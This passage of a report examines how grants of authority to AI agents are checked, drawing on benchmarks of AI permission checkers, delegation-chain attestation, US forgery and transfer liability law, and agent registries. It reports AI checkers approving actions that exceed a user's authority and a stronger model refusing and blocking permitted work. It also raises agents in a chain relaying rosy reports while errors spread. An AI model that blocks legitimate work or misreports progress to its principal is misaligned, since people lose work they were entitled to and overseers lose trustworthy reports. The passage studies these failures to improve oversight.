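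If Adler's agent had a $500 limit and granted another agent $600, an outsider would see the error. But granting $500 for a task that needed $20 would break no rule. Checking grants against limits might work even if the log hid principals' names, as long as the scopes were readable.

### Software that checks its own user's entries

Some encrypted messaging services keep a log of the public keys that belong to each account. The app on a user's phone regularly looks up the user's entry and compares it with the key on the phone. This is the easiest version of the monitoring problem, because the phone created the key and so holds the correct answer. An app with a complete record of Adler's grants could find forgeries by the same kind of comparison. Finding excessive grants requires judgement about what she wanted, and several recent studies tested whether AI can make that judgement.

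Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent attempted 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs on a shared system. The benchmark defined which objects the agent was allowed to change. In one case, a user asked the agent to remove old files without saying whose. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting another person's and the checker approved.

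During these runs, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence that stated the limits explicitly:

| Product | Excessive actions approved, original request | Excessive actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
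|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The high rates of wrong approval are mostly due to missing information. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Anthropic's checker did much better in the company's own test, blocking 89% of planted commands, but those commands were dangerous no matter who had asked for them. Like outside researchers, AI checkers can therefore often recognise an action that would be wrong for anyone, but they struggle when whether it is wrong depends on one person's wishes.

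More capable models did not solve the problem. Codex's checker wrongly approved 77 of 84 excessive actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's errors fell from 10 of 24 to one with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

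Even with the limits stated, some errors remained. In one set of results, Codex's checker rated 76 of the 84 excessive actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. In other cases the checker had only an identification number, which did not show whose job the agent was about to cancel.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an action that the benchmark classed as excessive. However, the researchers wrote these sentences from the benchmark's correct answers. Real users would have to write their own, and the participants in Yan's experiment who wrote standing rules approved more excessive actions than those who did not. The researchers also did not test the checker against anyone trying to deceive it.

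People make many errors on similar tasks when they lack information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) with an ordinary approval prompt. They approved 39 when they could also see a chronological log, and 29 when the screen presented the same facts in terms of their consequences. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, so most of the benefit came from having the facts. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

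An AI reviewer could try to infer the user's wishes from earlier choices. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested this on permission requests from mobile apps, and the model's decisions matched the user's 70.42% of the time. An imperfect match can still be useful, because users may change their minds when they see the model's reasons. Allowing for users' feedback and for some baseline tasks, the researchers put the success rate at 79% to 99%. In rare cases the model made a less safe choice than the user, and the researchers recommend that it leave uncertain decisions to the user. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar system called Janus. It applies the user's standing rules first, then passes anything they do not approve to an AI assistant, which can consult the user.

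Predicting Adler's preferences would do little to catch a forged grant that resembled Adler's usual ones. Software that watches a grant log would do better to reconcile the entries first and use AI only for questions of scope.

The software's maker decides how cautious the software is, and the maker's interests may differ from the user's. As in access reviews, people complain when work is blocked but may not complain about excessive permissions, so the maker has a reason to be lenient. If the company that sells the agent also provides the reviewer, it has another reason to keep interruptions rare.

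The software can act on what it finds only if it has permission to revoke grants and services respect the revocation. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested what happens when an agent's authority ends late in a task. Agents still caused an unauthorised effect in 13 of 15 runs without protection, but in none when the protection checked their authority at the moment of the action. Revoking a forged grant within seconds may therefore achieve little if the shop checked the grant a minute earlier and does not check it again.

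### Agents that vouch for other agents

When one agent passes work to another, the principal may not know that the second agent exists. Google DeepMind researchers propose an arrangement for such chains, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call "transitive accountability via attestation". Suppose that agent A hires agent B, and B hires agent C:

1. B monitors C's work.
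2. B summarises it in a report, for instance that C finished a task with a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of computing time.
3. B signs the report and sends it to A with its own progress update.
4. A checks how well B monitors, and does not monitor C directly.
5. A trusted third party certifies B's monitoring methods, so that A has grounds to rely on them.

The arrangement means A does not have to monitor C directly, which would be difficult. A has no contract with C, may use different software, and might not learn C's identity, because B may want to keep its suppliers secret. B also knows exactly what authority it gave C, which outside monitors do not, and it can respond to a problem by withdrawing the task and the permissions that went with it.

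B's incentives are weaker because it chose C, so an unfavorable report about C would reflect badly on B. B's signature proves that B wrote the report, not that the report is true. Certification helps if B is careless, but a certificate describes B's usual methods and does not guarantee that B followed them on this task. Tomašev and colleagues expect reputation to keep agents honest, because agents with poor records would win less work. They present a framework but no experiments, so it is unclear how well this would work.

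Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each agent passes on news of a problem 90% of the time (an invented figure), Adler will hear about a problem two reports away 81% of the time and one five reports away 59% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may also carry out any request that seems permissible without considering what the principal wanted. Small misunderstandings can then spread down the chain while every agent reports that the work is going well.

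Withdrawing authority is complicated when delegation chains overlap. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which an agent that received authority from two sources keeps its access when one of them withdraws. This is sensible for an agent that serves two departments, but it means that someone who discovers a bad grant has to find every other route by which the agent holds the same authority.

### Who pays when nobody looks

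People and companies have more reason to look for unauthorised credentials when they bear the loss. US law has two models, one for forged cheques and one for electronic payments.

The rule for cheques is section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact in their own statutes. Under the version in New Mexico Statutes' *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration* (2018), a customer who receives a bank statement has to examine it with "reasonable promptness" and tell the bank promptly about any forgery it reveals. A customer who fails to do so can lose money in several ways:

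- **Later forgeries.** The customer bears the loss from further forgeries by the same person if the bank paid them in good faith after the customer had had a reasonable time to check, up to 30 days, and before the customer reported the problem.
- **Earlier forgeries.** The customer bears these only if the bank proves that the delay caused it a loss.
- **After one year.** The customer can no longer claim for a forged signature at all, however careless the bank was. Hawaii Revised Statutes contain the same limit.

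If the bank's own carelessness contributed substantially to the loss, the two sides share it, except after the one-year limit.

Suppose a forger cashes a $1,000 cheque on the first day of every month from January. The first statement arrives on 31 January, and the customer reports the forgeries on 15 June. If the customer is allowed the full 30 days to report, the deadline is 2 March. The bank would normally bear the $3,000 paid from January to March, and the customer the $3,000 paid from April to June.

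The statement has to list only each cheque's number, amount and date, not who received the money. According to the law's official comments, customers who keep no records may be unable to identify a cheque from this, but helping them would raise costs for everyone. Customers are therefore expected to check the statement against their own records.

Consumers have much more protection when the payment is electronic. Regulation E sets the limits, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

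| Type of unauthorised transfer | When the consumer reports it | Most that the consumer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| With a lost or stolen card | Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
| With a lost or stolen card | Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement | $500 |
| With a lost or stolen card | After those 60 days | Up to $500 for earlier transfers, and no limit on later ones |
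| Without a card or other access device | Within 60 days of the bank sending the statement | Nothing |
| Without a card or other access device | After those 60 days | No limit on later transfers |

The bank has to prove that a prompt report would have prevented the additional losses. In an example from the official commentary of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a thief steals a card on Monday, and the owner finds out that day. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the owner reports the theft on Friday. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, calculates that the owner can lose $50 from the first transfer and $450 from the second, for a total of $500. If the thief had taken the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the owner would lose only $150, because a report by Wednesday night would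 have prevented only the $100 transfer.

Benton adds that a bank cannot charge consumers more because they were careless, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. Card networks usually promise that consumers will lose nothing, with some exceptions. The two-day deadline begins only when the consumer learns of the theft, so it may never begin for someone who doesn't check their account. Only the 60-day limit gives people much reason to read their statements.

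### Whether a duty to check makes people check

There seems to be little direct evidence on who could watch in the principal's place. The notes to the New Mexico statute describe a case in which a company's bookkeeper forged 211 cheques over 18 months. Each month the bank gave the statement, with copies of the cheques, directly to the bookkeeper. Senior officers reviewed the statements afterwards but missed the forgeries. The court held that the one-year limit ran separately for each statement, so the company could pursue claims only for the more recent cheques.

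The company had a legal duty to check, money at stake and people who looked, yet the fraud continued for a year and a half. One lawsuit cannot show how often this happens, because a customer who finds the first forged cheque has no reason to sue. The Inc21 survey, in which only 5% of customers knew about the charges on their phone bills, is broader evidence that bearing a loss is not enough to make people notice it.

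A risk too small for any one principal to worry about can justify considerable effort by an issuer that has to refund the victims. Suppose an issuer serves a million people, one in a thousand suffers a forged grant each year, and each forgery costs the victim $500. The average person expects to lose 50 cents a year, while reading a single notice takes $2 worth of time. If the issuer had to refund the victims, it would expect to pay $500,000 a year. A checking system that cost $100,000 and prevented half of the losses would save it $250,000 in refunds.

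The issuer can also improve its own security and look for patterns across many accounts, which no single principal can do. These are strong reasons to make issuers pay for forged grants, just as IKP required a CA to pay for a false certificate.

The case for making the issuer pay is weaker for grants that the principal approved. Northgate Pay has no way to know that Adler wanted only a $60 printer, and if it had to refund every regretted purchase, people would have less reason to read what they approve. Some would falsely deny having approved a grant. The issuer might respond by charging more or refusing grants above a small amount. Requiring the principal's signature would settle many disputes, because an issuer that could not produce one would have to pay. An issuer could fairly bear part of the loss from an excessive grant if its approval screen offered no narrower choice.

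Under both legal rules, the customer's deadline runs from a statement that shows a payment. A forged grant could sit unused for months before any money moved, so an alert from a grant log might arrive in time to prevent the first loss. But if the law started a deadline as soon as a grant entered the log, principals could lose their right to a refund for not reading a log that most of them would probably never open.

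### Who reads the records in current designs

Designers of authority records for agents rarely give the principal the job of reading them. Besides Mandato and ChainIT's Authority Protocol, three works describe relevant records. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of "A-corps", legal entities through which agents would do business. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studies ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on public blockchains. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) presents a theory of delegation based on a mandate, a record that the principal creates and can revoke.

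The table also includes Agent Name Service (ANS), a public registry of agents with a transparency log. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), which describes the registry, is an internet draft, a working document with no formal standing.

| Design | What the record contains | Who reads or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority Protocol | Grants, with their limits and periods | The service about to rely on a grant; later an auditor, regulator or reviewer |
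| ANS | Registrations of agents and later changes | Independent monitors, the registry and anyone connecting to an agent |
| A-corp registry | Owners and public keys | The other party to a transaction |
| Mandato | Actions under signed mandates, each with a declared purpose | People analysing compliance with EU data protection rules |
| ERC-8004 | Agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks of their work | Clients and independent validators |
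| *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* | The mandate and the agent's behaviour | The principal, who sees a controlled view of the record |

Most of these checks happen when another party is about to rely on an agent. That party has good reason to look then, because its own money may be at risk, and it can refuse the transaction. But it usually knows only what the record contains, so a forged grant that entered the record properly would pass. The independent checks in ERC-8004 might help, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working registry for them on the main blockchain networks it examined.

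Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the Authority Protocol with Jane, an invented finance director. She lets an agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Whenever the agent proposes a payment, software checks Jane's current authority, the agent's limits and the remaining budget. It then issues a credential that works once and only for that payment. A routine $3,800 invoice goes through without human involvement, while a $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs approval from Jane and a second person.

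These checks could stop an agent from exceeding its grant even if nobody read the log, but they are less useful if the grant itself is false. The remaining risks ChainIT lists include a break-in at its own issuing systems and the deception of authorised people. The white paper notes that commerce by agents "removes the human who would otherwise have noticed that the answer was wrong". It reports no trials, and it makes each organisation responsible for the rules that organisation sets.

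ANS comes closest to CT, and one version is already in use. GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names and employs one of the draft's authors, runs a public registry in which every agent has a transparency log entry. The log records who an agent is and which version of its software is registered, but not what a user has allowed it to do, which is recorded in a separate delegation token.

The draft describes software called an Agent Integrity Monitor, which compares an agent's live address records and published description with the versions in the log. It should notice changed address records within 24 hours. A monitor can only report a mismatch. The registry must receive reports from more than one monitor and verify the evidence itself before it acts. It first hides the agent from search services, a step it can reverse, and then considers permanent revocation.

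Requiring several reports protects agents against a dishonest monitor, but it could delay the response when only one monitor has noticed a real problem. The monitors compare an agent with its own registration, so they would find nothing wrong with an agent that an impostor had registered.

An impostor could register an agent after briefly hijacking a company's domain, because the registry checks only who controls the domain at the time of registration. If the company already had an agent at the same address under a different operator, under the draft the registry would revoke the older registration. The company would probably notice when other agents stopped accepting its agent. If the impostor chose an unused address within the domain, no existing registration would be revoked, and the company would have to check the log itself to find the new entry.
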